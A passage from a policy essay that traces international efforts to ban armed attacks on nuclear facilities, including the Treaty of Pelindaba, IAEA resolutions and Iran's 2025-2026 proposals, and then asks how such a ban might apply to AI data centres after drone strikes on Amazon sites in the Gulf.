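Under Article 11 of the 1996 Treaty of Pelindaba, each party promises not to take, assist or encourage "any action aimed at an armed attack by conventional or other means" against nuclear installations in the African nuclear-weapon-free zone. No other nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty has such a clause. The definition of an installation is almost as wide as the one in the India-Pakistan agreement. It includes research reactors, enrichment plants, fuel stores and any other place with nuclear material or significant quantities of radioactive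 material.

The drafters could make the ban this broad because the treaty's other articles already limited what nuclear facilities could be used for. Parties give up nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. A party that suspects a breach first asks the other government for an explanation, and can then complain to the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, which the treaty created. The commission can ask the IAEA to inspect. The parties can then meet to make recommendations, and the African Union can refer the matter to the Security Council. This procedure suits a search for secret weapons work better than a bombing, where the main questions would be who did it and how to stop them.

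Article 11 protects installations anywhere in the zone, including those of African states that have not joined the treaty, but it binds only the parties. Under the treaty's protocols for outside powers, the nuclear powers can promise not to use or test nuclear weapons in the zone, and states with territories there can accept most of the treaty's rules. None of the protocols includes Article 11. An American or French conventional strike on a reactor in Africa would therefore not violate Article 11, even if both governments had ratified every protocol open to them.

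Within Africa, Article 11 mainly forbids attacks that few governments have had any reason to make. The best-known attack on an African nuclear site was an act of sabotage in December 1982, when a member of the African National Congress's armed wing planted four bombs at South Africa's Koeberg power station, which had not yet started up. Article 11 would not have bound the saboteurs, but a neighbouring state that was party to the treaty would have broken it by helping them.

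### What each text left out

The table compares the three with the Geneva draft as it stood in 1992.

| | Geneva draft | IAEA resolutions | India-Pakistan agreement | African treaty, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Any state that joined | None; recommendations to all members | Two | More than forty African states |
| Facilities covered | Disputed: large sources of radioactivity, or all facilities | Peaceful facilities; for Security Council action in 1990, only safeguarded ones | Nearly all types, whatever their size or purpose | Nearly all types in the zone |
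| Listing | A register that the UN Secretary-General would check | None | Secret lists exchanged every year | None |
| Verification | Fact-finding after a complaint; role of safeguards disputed | Existing safeguards; the agency would examine an attack | None | Safeguards on all parties; inspection after a complaint |
| Remedy | Report to the Security Council, then a meeting of the parties | Security Council action and voluntary help for the victim | None | Meeting of the parties, then possible referral to the Security Council |

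The IAEA's members avoided the dispute over thresholds because they never had to apply their rule to a particular site. They could also call for a ban on attacks on "peaceful" facilities without deciding who would judge whether a facility was peaceful. But a government could vote for the resolution and then bomb a reactor without breaking any new obligation. When Iran tried in 1990 to add a consequence, a direction to the Security Council to act, members had to choose which facilities qualified, and the agreement of 1985 and 1987 broke down over the issue that had divided the Geneva talks.

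India and Pakistan avoided the dispute over safeguards by leaving out inspectors. This was possible because each had plants that it would not open to inspectors and feared would be attacked, so both gained from a ban that applied whatever a plant's purpose. A larger treaty would have lacked this balance. Israel would not have promised to spare Iraq's facilities on those terms, and Iraq would have had little to offer in return. The agreement's text was simple, but it gave the two governments no independent way to check a list of facilities or settle an accusation.

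African states, by contrast, required safeguards of every member of their treaty. They did not need India, Pakistan or Israel to accept this, and all the treaty's members had already agreed to give up nuclear weapons. But the governments most able to bomb an African reactor were outside the treaty. By 2009 Iran, Iraq, Israel and the United States had attacked nuclear facilities, and none of them was bound by the African treaty or the India-Pakistan agreement.

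## New attacks and new calls for a ban, 2022 to 2026

On 4 March 2022 Russian troops captured the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. No army had taken a working nuclear power station by force before. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, and they attacked Iran again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. Governments have since argued in Vienna, New York and Geneva about banning such attacks, but they have not agreed on any new binding rule.

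### Resolutions against Russia

The first responses concerned Russia's conduct alone. The IAEA's governing board adopted a resolution on Ukraine the day before Russian troops took the Zaporizhzhia plant, and the agency's members passed several more. *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2024), a draft resolution for the IAEA General Conference, expressed grave concern that Russia had ignored calls to stop all actions at Ukraine's nuclear facilities and withdraw its forces.

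The UN General Assembly had already adopted a resolution on the subject, *Safety and security of nuclear facilities of Ukraine*, in July 2024, by 99 votes to 9 with 60 abstentions. The resolution, whose sponsors included the United States and Sweden, opens by recalling every state's duty under the UN Charter not to use force against another. Such resolutions were easy for most governments to support because they made demands only of Russia.

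Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, tried to get both armies to accept practical rules. In September 2022 he proposed a protection zone around the plant, much like the zones that West Germany had described in 1982. In May 2023 he gave the Security Council five principles:

- Nobody should attack the plant, or launch attacks from it.
- Nobody should keep heavy weapons there, or troops who could attack from it.
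- Nobody should endanger its outside power supply.
- Both sides should protect the equipment essential to its safety from attack and sabotage.
- Nobody should do anything to undermine these principles.

The third principle covers a danger that Lidgard overlooked in 1981, when he suggested that an army could safely cut a station's power lines. But the Council did not put the principles into a resolution, and neither Russia nor Ukraine signed them. According to *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, drones damaged one reactor's containment structure in April 2024 without causing a release. That December, a drone hit an IAEA vehicle during a staff rotation. The IAEA has done better with short local truces. Okuroğlu (2026) reports in *UAEA Başkanı Grossi* that one took effect on the front line near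 the plant on 5 June 2026.

### Iran's draft of September 2025

Iran took up the idea of a general rule. It says that it and other delegations tried for several years to put a ban on attacking safeguarded facilities into IAEA documents, but that "certain parties" repeatedly prevented consensus. In September 2025, three months after the bombing, Iran submitted a draft resolution to the IAEA's General Conference with Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela.

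*Proposed resolution by Iran several other countries at the IAEA General Conference* (2025), from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, outlines a resolution asking members to treat any attack or threat of attack on peaceful, safeguarded facilities as a serious violation of international law and a threat to international peace. The sponsors also wanted assurances for countries with peaceful programmes, and dialogue as the only way to deal with legitimate concerns. Most of this repeated what members had adopted in 1985 and 1990. The resolution would have been a recommendation and would not have started treaty negotiations.

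The new element was a paragraph that "strongly condemns the deliberate and unlawful attacks" of June 2025, quoted in EWN's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* (2025). Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, told members that the draft was not directed against any state, which is hard to reconcile with that paragraph. The draft introduced a new kind of linkage, between a general rule and a judgment on a particular war. A government might have been willing to repeat the rule but not to condemn the United States, and the sponsors gave it no way to do one without the other.

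On 18 September Najafi announced that the sponsors would not ask for a vote, and according to Newsday they put off action until the 2026 conference. He described this as a goodwill gesture that several members had requested, but also said that many states had reported "severe pressure and intimidation" from the United States. TRT World's *Iran retracts its UN resolution over nuclear site attacks* cites Western diplomats who said Washington had warned that it would cut its IAEA funding if members passed the resolution and curtailed Israel's rights in the agency.

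Howard Solomon, the senior American diplomat at the meeting, replied that the draft gave a "deeply inaccurate picture of recent events" and that members would have overwhelmingly defeated it. Nobody can check that prediction without a vote. Both accounts may be right, since American pressure could have produced the majority that Solomon predicted. Iran had some reason to hope for support, because in July the BRICS countries, including Brazil, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, had said the strikes violated international law (The Times of Israel, *BRICS forum, in Brazil, condemns US, Israeli airstrikes on Iran*, 2025).

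European governments were more guarded. In one sentence of the *EU Statement at the General Debate of the 69th Regular Session* (2025), they noted the IAEA's earlier resolutions and said they were "concerned over the potential implications" of armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, without naming an attacker.

### The claim of prevention

Israel said in 2025 that it could not allow Iran to develop nuclear weapons and feared that Iran was close to having them. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, to help defend Israel. Solomon described Iran's uranium enrichment as "a grave and growing threat to Israel and the region". Israel had justified its 1981 bombing of Osirak in much the same way, but the United States joined the rest of the Council in condemning that raid. In 2025 the United States was one of the attackers and could have vetoed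 any condemnation.

Lawyers who accept that a state may strike first in self-defence generally require the other side's attack to be imminent. The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent shortly before the strikes. If enriched further to about 90 per cent, that would be enough for about ten weapons, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). This was strong evidence of Iran's capability but much weaker evidence that it was about to attack. Defenders of the strikes answer that a state that waits for clear signs of a nuclear attack may wait too long.

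They can also argue that Israel and Iran were already at war, since the two had fired missiles at each other in April and October 2024. If so, the lawfulness of a strike would depend mainly on the rules for choosing targets. Article 56 would not help Iran, because it does not list enrichment plants and because Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol. But the exchanges had stopped more than seven months before June 2025, which weakens the argument.

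Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Najafi on "Prohibition of All Forms of Attacks"*, argued that the right of self-defence could not be stretched to cover planned attacks on safeguarded facilities. He also claimed that the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had reaffirmed, by consensus, an "absolute prohibition" on such attacks. This is an overstatement, because the conference called on states to abide by the IAEA's 2009 decision, in which members had only noted their earlier resolutions. A joint statement published by Iran's mission in September 2026 makes a similar claim about the Security Council, which had condemned one raid in 1981, not attacks on nuclear facilities in general.

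Iran has a stronger argument under the Charter itself. If the strikes were not self-defence, they were unlawful whatever they hit. In *Iran Statement at the Special Session of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), Iran's representative said such attacks breach the ban on aggression, which he called a peremptory norm. One delegation in Geneva had used nearly the same reasoning in 1987 to oppose size thresholds. But, as with Osirak, a special ban on attacking nuclear facilities would add most when the attacker has a good claim to self-defence, which is also when governments are least willing to be bound by it.

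### Safeguarded sites that nobody can inspect

Iran limited its draft to peaceful facilities under safeguards, as the IAEA's members had done in 1990. Najafi said the agency had verified that the facilities it inspected were exclusively peaceful. But the IAEA had said before the strikes that it could not confirm that Iran's whole programme was peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day.

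Israel and its allies have continued to give this answer. When the board called on Iran in June 2026 to account for its uranium, the Israeli foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, said the vote underlined a "clear violation" of Iran's treaty commitments and asked for the matter to go to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany sponsored that resolution with the United States. On 9 September the four got the board to report Iran to the Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). China, Russia and Iran said the agency had no legal grounds for this. If a ban protected only sites whose owners complied with safeguards, an attacker could cite the owner's breach to justify the attack.

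The strikes also showed that an attack can end the inspections on which a site's protection depends, a problem the Geneva drafters had not discussed. The IAEA (2026) reports that it withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025 for their safety and stopped all verification at Iranian sites in February 2026. Iran now says it will cooperate only as far as "circumstances and safety permit".

Drafters could avoid this by protecting any site covered by a safeguards agreement, whether or not inspectors can reach it. Iran's agreement is still in force, though, so the ban would then protect places that no outsider had seen for more than a year, along with any uranium in them. In September 2026, President Trump said he was ready to strike "Pickaxe", a fortified underground site near Natanz, if a threat arose there, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising a Bloomberg report. Iran's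 own draft would not have protected the site if Iran has never placed it under safeguards.

Najafi also warned that if governments tolerated attacks on safeguarded facilities, the safeguards system would become "a list of military targets" and states would hide more. He was arguing for a ban, but his warning also shows what governments would have risked by listing their sites on the Geneva register.

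### Power stations under attack

Power reactors, which had worried Sweden most, came under attack in 2026. Iran counts seventeen waves of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities since 2025. It says one of them hit a structure 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr and that people were killed or injured. Bushehr was unfinished when Iraq bombed it in the 1980s but is now a working power station.

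On 17 May a drone hit a generator just outside Barakah, the only nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and started a fire. The plant had to use its backup generators, but radiation levels stayed normal. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the Emirates blamed pro-Iranian militias in Iraq.

Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia asked for a special meeting of the IAEA's board, which took place on 5 June. Grossi said an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", and warned that a strike on a working plant like Barakah could release a very large amount of radioactivity. The Emirati delegate asked other governments to condemn attacks on civilian plants and do more to protect them, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE urges stronger global protection for peaceful nuclear facilities* (2026). At the same meeting, Iran called for new norms that would prohibit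 attacks on safeguarded installations "under any and all circumstances".

The Emirates and Iran made similar requests but had different things to protect. The Emirates has a power station but no enrichment plant. Iran has both, and its enrichment plants are what Israel and the United States have wanted to destroy. The table applies the Geneva drafters' three clauses, and Iran's 2025 draft, to five recent attacks. As before, it assumes that all the governments had accepted the rule and registered every site they could, and that the listed-facilities and release clauses used the register definition.

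| Attack | Listed-facilities clause | All-facilities clause | Release clause | Iran's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of Zaporizhzhia, 2022 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, as nothing escaped | Forbidden, if capture counts as attack |
| Bombing of the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, 2025 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden, if the plants counted as peaceful |
| Bombing of the unfuelled Khondab reactor near Arak, 2025 | Allowed | Arguably forbidden | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
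| Strike 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, 2026 | Forbidden, if it harmed the plant or its staff | Forbidden, on the same condition | Allowed, unless radioactivity escaped | Forbidden, if the structure was part of the plant |
| Drone strike at Barakah, 2026 | Forbidden only if a state did it | Forbidden only if a state did it | Allowed, as nothing escaped | Forbidden only if a state did it |

A narrow ban would have protected the Ukrainian plant but allowed the strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Khondab. None of the texts deals well with Barakah, because the Geneva drafters had limited an attack to an "act by a State" and Iran's draft was addressed to states. Drones have made this gap more serious because they allow a militia to reach a power station in another country.

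### Two conferences and two statements in 2026

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference on 22 May, five days after the attack on Barakah, without agreeing on a final document. They had repeatedly weakened the draft, removing a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and a call for new American-Russian arms talks. Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted by Geo News (2026), said on the last day that the text still covered "attacks on nuclear infrastructure". The president of the conference did not put the draft forward for adoption, so that passage has no official standing.

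The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document, which contained passages on Zaporizhzhia. In 2026 several countries were prepared to obstruct agreement, and the five recognised nuclear powers were divided, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The conferences work by consensus, so a state accused of attacking a nuclear plant can keep the accusation out of the final document.

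Iran brought its proposal back to the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026. It asked members to examine the legal, institutional and technical aspects of attacks and to hold those responsible to account, according to Mehr News Agency's *Barring Iran nuclear chief violates sovereign rights*. On 17 September it joined fourteen other states in a statement calling for a clear prohibition on attacking peaceful facilities under safeguards. The statement is a political commitment by its signatories and is not legally binding. The other signatories were Belarus, Brazil, Burkina Faso, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iraq, Nicaragua, Niger, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe, as listed in Tehran Times' *15 nations call for ban on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities*.

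In October Iran read a similar statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. This one had twelve signatories. Eritrea had joined, but Brazil, Indonesia, Iraq and South Africa were missing. Losing Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa weakened the statement most, since they were best placed to attract governments that did not want to take Iran's side.

The twelve declared that nuclear facilities must "never, under any circumstances" be attacked or threatened with attack, almost the same words the Geneva drafters had used. The statement is unclear about which facilities it covers. In the full text that Mehr News Agency published in Persian, some paragraphs refer to peaceful facilities under safeguards, while the central sentence refers to nuclear facilities without either qualification. Pakistan, which signed, has plants outside safeguards and would gain from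 the wider reading. In 1990 it voted for India's attempt to remove the word "safeguarded" from the IAEA's resolution. None of the statement's eight paragraphs proposes a treaty or names a forum for negotiating one.

### The sponsors' own record

Russia supported all these texts while its army held Zaporizhzhia. At the IAEA's 2022 conference, about fifty states had condemned its actions at Ukrainian plants. In October 2024 Britain accused Russia in the First Committee of "recklessly risking the safe operation" of those plants, according to the UN's *Delegate Tells First Committee*. Iran had tried to bomb Osirak in 1980, and Iraq, which signed the September statement, had bombed Bushehr. In March 2026 the European Union criticised Iran for attacking several countries in its region.

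The United States sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on Ukraine, which reminded states of their duty not to use force, but bombed three Iranian nuclear sites less than a year later.

A state's bad record does not make its proposal wrong. A binding ban would restrain Russia and Iran along with everyone else, though how much would depend on its wording. Russia says it is protecting Zaporizhzhia from Ukrainian attacks, so it can support a ban on "attacks" without leaving the plant. The Geneva definition would have made this harder, because it also covered interference with a plant's operation and injury to its staff.

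### Where a rule might come from

Since 2022, governments have used the Conference on Disarmament to condemn attacks on nuclear facilities, but it is not known to have opened negotiations on a ban. At the Conference, the Group of 21 strongly condemned Israel's strikes of June 2025, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, spoke on 17 February 2026, eleven days before the second war. The Conference works by consensus, so any member, including Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, could block a text that described its own conduct as illegal.

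The IAEA's members can only vote on recommendations. In 1990 the American delegation told them that the subject should be handled elsewhere. In 2025 it also criticized the draft's account of events, and the reported threat to the agency's budget gave members another reason not to act. Iran says American threats to cut funding also kept Israel in the agency after the attack on Osirak.

*Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* argues that governments need to examine how well states observe the existing prohibitions and how to strengthen them. Grossi's five principles are the most developed model so far. They avoid the question of a plant's purpose, and they cover weapons on the site and its power supply as well as direct hits. Governments could extend them to power stations elsewhere without first settling the status of enrichment plants. But they would have to be willing to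 commit before a war, and Russia and Ukraine were unwilling to sign the principles even during one.

Horibe's suggestion of agreements between neighbours might suit the Persian Gulf. The Bushehr and Barakah nuclear plants both stand on its shores, and the countries around it get much of their drinking water from the sea, so a large release of radioactive material from either plant could harm all of them. Iran and the Emirates could promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, as India and Pakistan did in 1988. The agreement would need to cover militias as well as armies, and it would not restrain Israel or the United States, the two governments that have bombed Iran's nuclear sites since 2025.

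## What the failure suggests for protecting AI compute

The first known military strikes on large commercial data centres took place in the same war in which a drone reached the Barakah power station. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack shut down two of the three groups of data centres that make up Amazon's Emirati region. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged.

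Accounts differ on what happened at Amazon's data centre in Bahrain. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" only the two Emirati sites and that a drone had exploded near the Bahraini one, according to ETV Bharat's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats all three as deliberate targets. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis in Just Security, says it is unclear whether the drone missed the Bahraini data centre or was aimed at something else.

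Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the strikes interrupted banking and payments. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described Amazon's sites in both countries as still offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon was telling customers to move elsewhere and gave no date for recovery, and that the Emirates was considering underground data centres.

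In a later and much less certain report, *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that Iranian cruise missiles had reportedly destroyed an Amazon site in response to American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, where Iran has been building a nuclear power station. Williams does not say what the Americans hit, and nobody has confirmed the strike in Bahrain.

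Iranian state television said Iran had attacked the data centres in March "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. There is no public evidence that any army was using them, and American rules generally require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises. The sites were ordinary cloud facilities, and much of what they ran had nothing to do with AI. No government is known to have bombed any of the giant sites that companies build mainly for AI.

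### A building that serves civilians and an army

No treaty gives data centres special protection like that of Article 56 for nuclear power stations. They are covered only by the general rules, which bind Iran, Israel and the United States as customary law. As Just Security explains, Amazon's contracts with the American military do not by themselves make its data centres targets. The particular building must contribute to military action now or be intended to do so later, and its loss must bring the attacker a definite advantage. Storing intelligence or running military AI would be enough, but having trained a military model before the war would not.

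An attacker in doubt must presume that the site is civilian. If Iran really struck the data centres to find out what they did, it broke this rule. According to Just Security, Iran more likely suspected military use, in which case the lawfulness of the strikes depends on how good its evidence was.

Under the prevailing view, once an army uses part of a data centre, the whole building becomes a lawful target. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of the civilian servers inside should count separately when judging if the damage was excessive. If nine-tenths of a building's servers held payroll and medical records and the rest processed drone footage, the United States and Israel would not count the loss of the civilian servers, at least if the attacker could not hit one part without the other. The ICRC would count it, and would also expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as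 a cyber operation against the military servers alone. Both sides would count foreseeable deaths among patients, but not customers' trouble in reaching their bank accounts, unless it led to physical harm such as severe hunger.

States must take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attack, so armies that use commercial data centres have duties too. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents in a separate data centre, so North Korean attacks on that centre in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Israel argues that commercial companies offer computing power it could not get from state-owned sites. *Bombing Clouds* (2026), from the technology and peace foundation ICT4Peace, warns that putting military data and models in shared clouds makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target.

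### Proposals to strike data centres

Some strategists were treating data centres as targets before the Gulf war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival become the first and only one to build an AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field. They expect other powers would sabotage the project, probably by covert cyberattack and in the extreme case by bombing the data centres. Since each government knows this, they argue, none can safely race for sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They also recommend building data centres far from cities to spare civilians if an attack came.

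Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims leading to two conclusions and examines the grounds for each. For this kind of deterrence to work, a government would have to detect a rival's project in time, be able to set it back for long enough to matter, and expect the rival to accept the loss without retaliating. The Gulf strikes offer mixed evidence on whether an attack can cause a long enough setback. A few drones put buildings out of use for more than six months, but Amazon could tell its customers to switch to servers in other parts of the world.

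Other critics object that open threats could provoke the escalation they are meant to prevent. They say nuclear deterrence succeeded as much by luck as by strategy, and they would put more effort into international safeguards.

The idea has since come closer to official policy discussions. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urges American policymakers to hold an exercise on under what conditions and how they might block a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents the study as a call to bomb, but the passages it quotes describe missiles and bombs as the most dangerous option and suggest that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

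*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It did not discuss data centres that militaries also use.

Some proposals to restrict AI by treaty also allow the use of force. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The draft would ban large training runs and create an agency to inspect declared sites. It would also allow "Protective Actions", which could include destroying AI hardware as a last resort, and set up a dispute process to keep such actions to a minimum. In 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by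 air strike.

### Proposals to protect them

The proposals for protecting AI compute are less specific. In the World Economic Forum article *When data centres become targets*, Jabbour (2026) calls on governments to treat AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure and computing power as a national utility. UNIDIR suggests discussing the protection of dual-use infrastructure in the UN's new Global Mechanism on the security of information technology, and is helping to write voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. No government is known to have submitted a treaty text banning attacks on data centres.

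The closest discussion of how to write such a rule concerns cyber operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered a treaty banning attacks on other states' critical infrastructure and concluded that it would be hard to write one without defining the types of infrastructure covered. But governments may treat anything left off a list as a permitted target. To avoid this, Carnegie defined the ban by an operation's effects instead of its target.

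The Geneva drafters tried both approaches. Their release clause depended on an attack's effects, so it would have allowed any attack whose planners could avoid releasing radioactive material. A rule against cutting off hospital services would likewise allow an attack on a data centre that no hospital used.

### What a ban would be for

Writers on data centres have paid little attention to the Geneva talks, so most of the parallels between the talks and protecting data centres are inferences. The first parallel concerns the aim of a ban, which its supporters in Geneva never agreed on.

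A government might want to protect data centres because civilians depend on them, because it fears that bombing a rival's most advanced AI site would start a war between nuclear powers, or because it wants every country to be able to develop AI without being attacked for it. The first reason would cover Amazon's Emirati sites, which served banks and shops, but it might not cover a site that only trains new models, because civilian services would keep running if training stopped. The second would give that training site the highest priority and leave out the Emirati ones. A modest research centre in a developing country might qualify only under the third, much as small research reactors did in Geneva.

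Drafters could try to combine the aims by protecting every data centre, but few governments would promise never to attack one, which is what the all-facilities clause would have required for nuclear sites. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, counts more than 12,000 data centres worldwide, 45 per cent of them in the United States. Some are on military bases.

### One treaty or two

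Negotiators would probably link a ban on attacking AI compute to a treaty limiting dangerous AI, as the Geneva talks linked a ban on attacking nuclear facilities to a treaty on radiological weapons. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts such a treaty, borrowing principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither of those two agreements includes a promise not to attack inspected sites.

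There is a good reason to settle the two questions together. The superintelligence treaty would require governments to declare any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An enemy could use the declarations as a target list, as Najafi said of safeguarded nuclear sites. A government might therefore declare its sites only in exchange for a promise that nobody would attack sites that followed the rules. African states made a similar bargain in the Treaty of Pelindaba.

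Linking a ban on attacks to limits on AI carries the same risk as in Geneva. If governments cannot agree on the limits, the ban will be delayed too. A separate ban could go ahead sooner, but governments that fear a rival's AI would give up sabotage without getting any limit on that AI in return.

Whether a ban on attacks should come with limits on what a site does depends on the site. A ban could stand alone for the Emirati data centres, whose value to civilians was obvious. But the governments most afraid of the largest AI sites would find it hard to accept a ban on attacking them without such limits.

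### A register entry for the largest data centre

The Geneva register is a useful test because it required governments to record specific facts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the capacity to supply its computing hardware. That is close to the electrical output of the power station in Lidgard's 1981 speech. The table contains the facts for an entry under the 1992 draft.

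| What the draft required | Entry for New Carlisle | Does the requirement work? |
|---|---|---|
| One of five types of facility | Data centre with specialised AI chips | No, it needs a new type |
| Exact location | New Carlisle, Indiana, United States | Yes, once someone defines the edges of the site |
| Size above a threshold | About 1,037 MW of IT power | Only with a new unit and a new threshold |
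| Has reached first criticality and is not decommissioned | In operation, growing to about 1,925 MW by 2028 | Not as written, and the new buildings are a problem |
| Check against IAEA documents or by a visit | Satellite images, building permits, visit by experts | Yes for size, no for use |
| Peaceful purpose, if the treaty required it | Unknown | No, as no inspectorate exists |

Epoch reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, which gives New Carlisle a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The second-largest site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, could therefore be the largest. Cooling adds to the total. Epoch usually multiplies by 1.2 for a company like Amazon, so New Carlisle as a whole might need about 1,240 megawatts. A treaty would have to specify which figure counted, and the depositary could establish that figure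 by visiting the site and reading the electrical specifications.

Chip counts would measure a site's computing capacity better than megawatts, since newer chips do more computing with the same power. But outsiders can estimate power from the cooling equipment on the roof, while counting chips requires the owner's help.

Either way, the threshold would soon be out of date. Epoch AI measures each site's computing capacity by the number of H100 chips that would match it, and finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, the largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. If the trend has held, a threshold set at that level would have been about a tenth of the largest site's capacity two years later.

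The threshold also depends on the treaty's aim. Sixteen H100s with their servers need roughly 20 kilowatts, and a treaty meant to detect secret projects may need a threshold that low. Epoch generally starts tracking a site at about 100 megawatts, five thousand times as much. A treaty meant to prevent war over the largest projects could use that threshold and cover a manageable number of sites. The Geneva drafters never agreed on a threshold for reactors, even though the proposed values differed by only a factor of ten.

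Epoch AI found the site from public evidence and, according to its *AI data centers*, has also studied Huawei's Horinger site in China. A register would therefore reveal little about the location of large sites that a foreign government did not already know. Defining a site's boundary is harder. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, with a rule of thumb of less than 10 kilometres between them. An army that applied this literally might have to avoid a wide area of farms and roads. If the register instead listed each building, every extension at New Carlisle would need a new entry, and an enemy could attack it before its owner filed the papers.

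The computers' uses are secret. Companies guard their customers' names and their own training methods, and Epoch notes that operators can divide one site among many users. Just Security cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's models during the war with Iran, presumably in Amazon data centres, but nobody has said publicly whether New Carlisle was one of them. A site's uses can also change, so even an honest entry under "purpose" could be out of date the next day.

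This is harder for AI compute than for nuclear facilities, because IAEA inspectors can count and measure nuclear material, but computing leaves nothing comparable to measure. The superintelligence draft refers to "chip-use verification", methods that would show what particular chips are running, and to a new agency that would apply them. Governments would have to create that agency and trust it inside their most valuable facilities. The alternative is to protect listed sites whatever their purpose, as India and Pakistan do. Each government would then have to promise not to attack data centres that might be helping its enemy in wartime.

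The three versions of the main promise also give different results. The listed-facilities clause could cover New Carlisle once the drafters added data centres to the list. The all-facilities clause would have the problem of the 12,000. The release clause would allow any attack on New Carlisle, since a data centre has no radioactive material to release.

### Interference without bombs

The broad Geneva definition of an attack, applied to a data centre, would cover planting a computer virus, cutting a cable or bombing a power line. Read literally, it could also cover export controls that stopped the owner from replacing broken chips, or a government order to shut down a dangerous model. Drafters would have to exclude these last two, perhaps by exempting trade measures and by counting only interference with another state's site without that state's consent.

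Excluding cyberattacks would be more serious. They are the first step in the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, and the CNAS study describes them as less likely to start a war. A ban limited to bombs would leave the most tempting method available, but adding cyberattacks would forbid something intelligence agencies do regularly and make the ban much harder to enforce. Geneva's fact-finders could have examined a bomb crater, whereas investigators of a data centre failure might first have to prove that someone had attacked it, using records that the company would not want to hand over.

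The all-facilities clause would have banned threats as well as attacks. Deterrence by sabotage relies on threats, so a government could not have accepted that clause and kept the policy. The listed-facilities clause would have banned only attacks, so a government could still have threatened a listed facility it had promised not to attack.

### States with much compute and states with little

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which published the paper, notes that the United States currently dominates data centre construction. The five largest planned sites on Epoch's list are all American, although Epoch mostly tracks sites in the United States.

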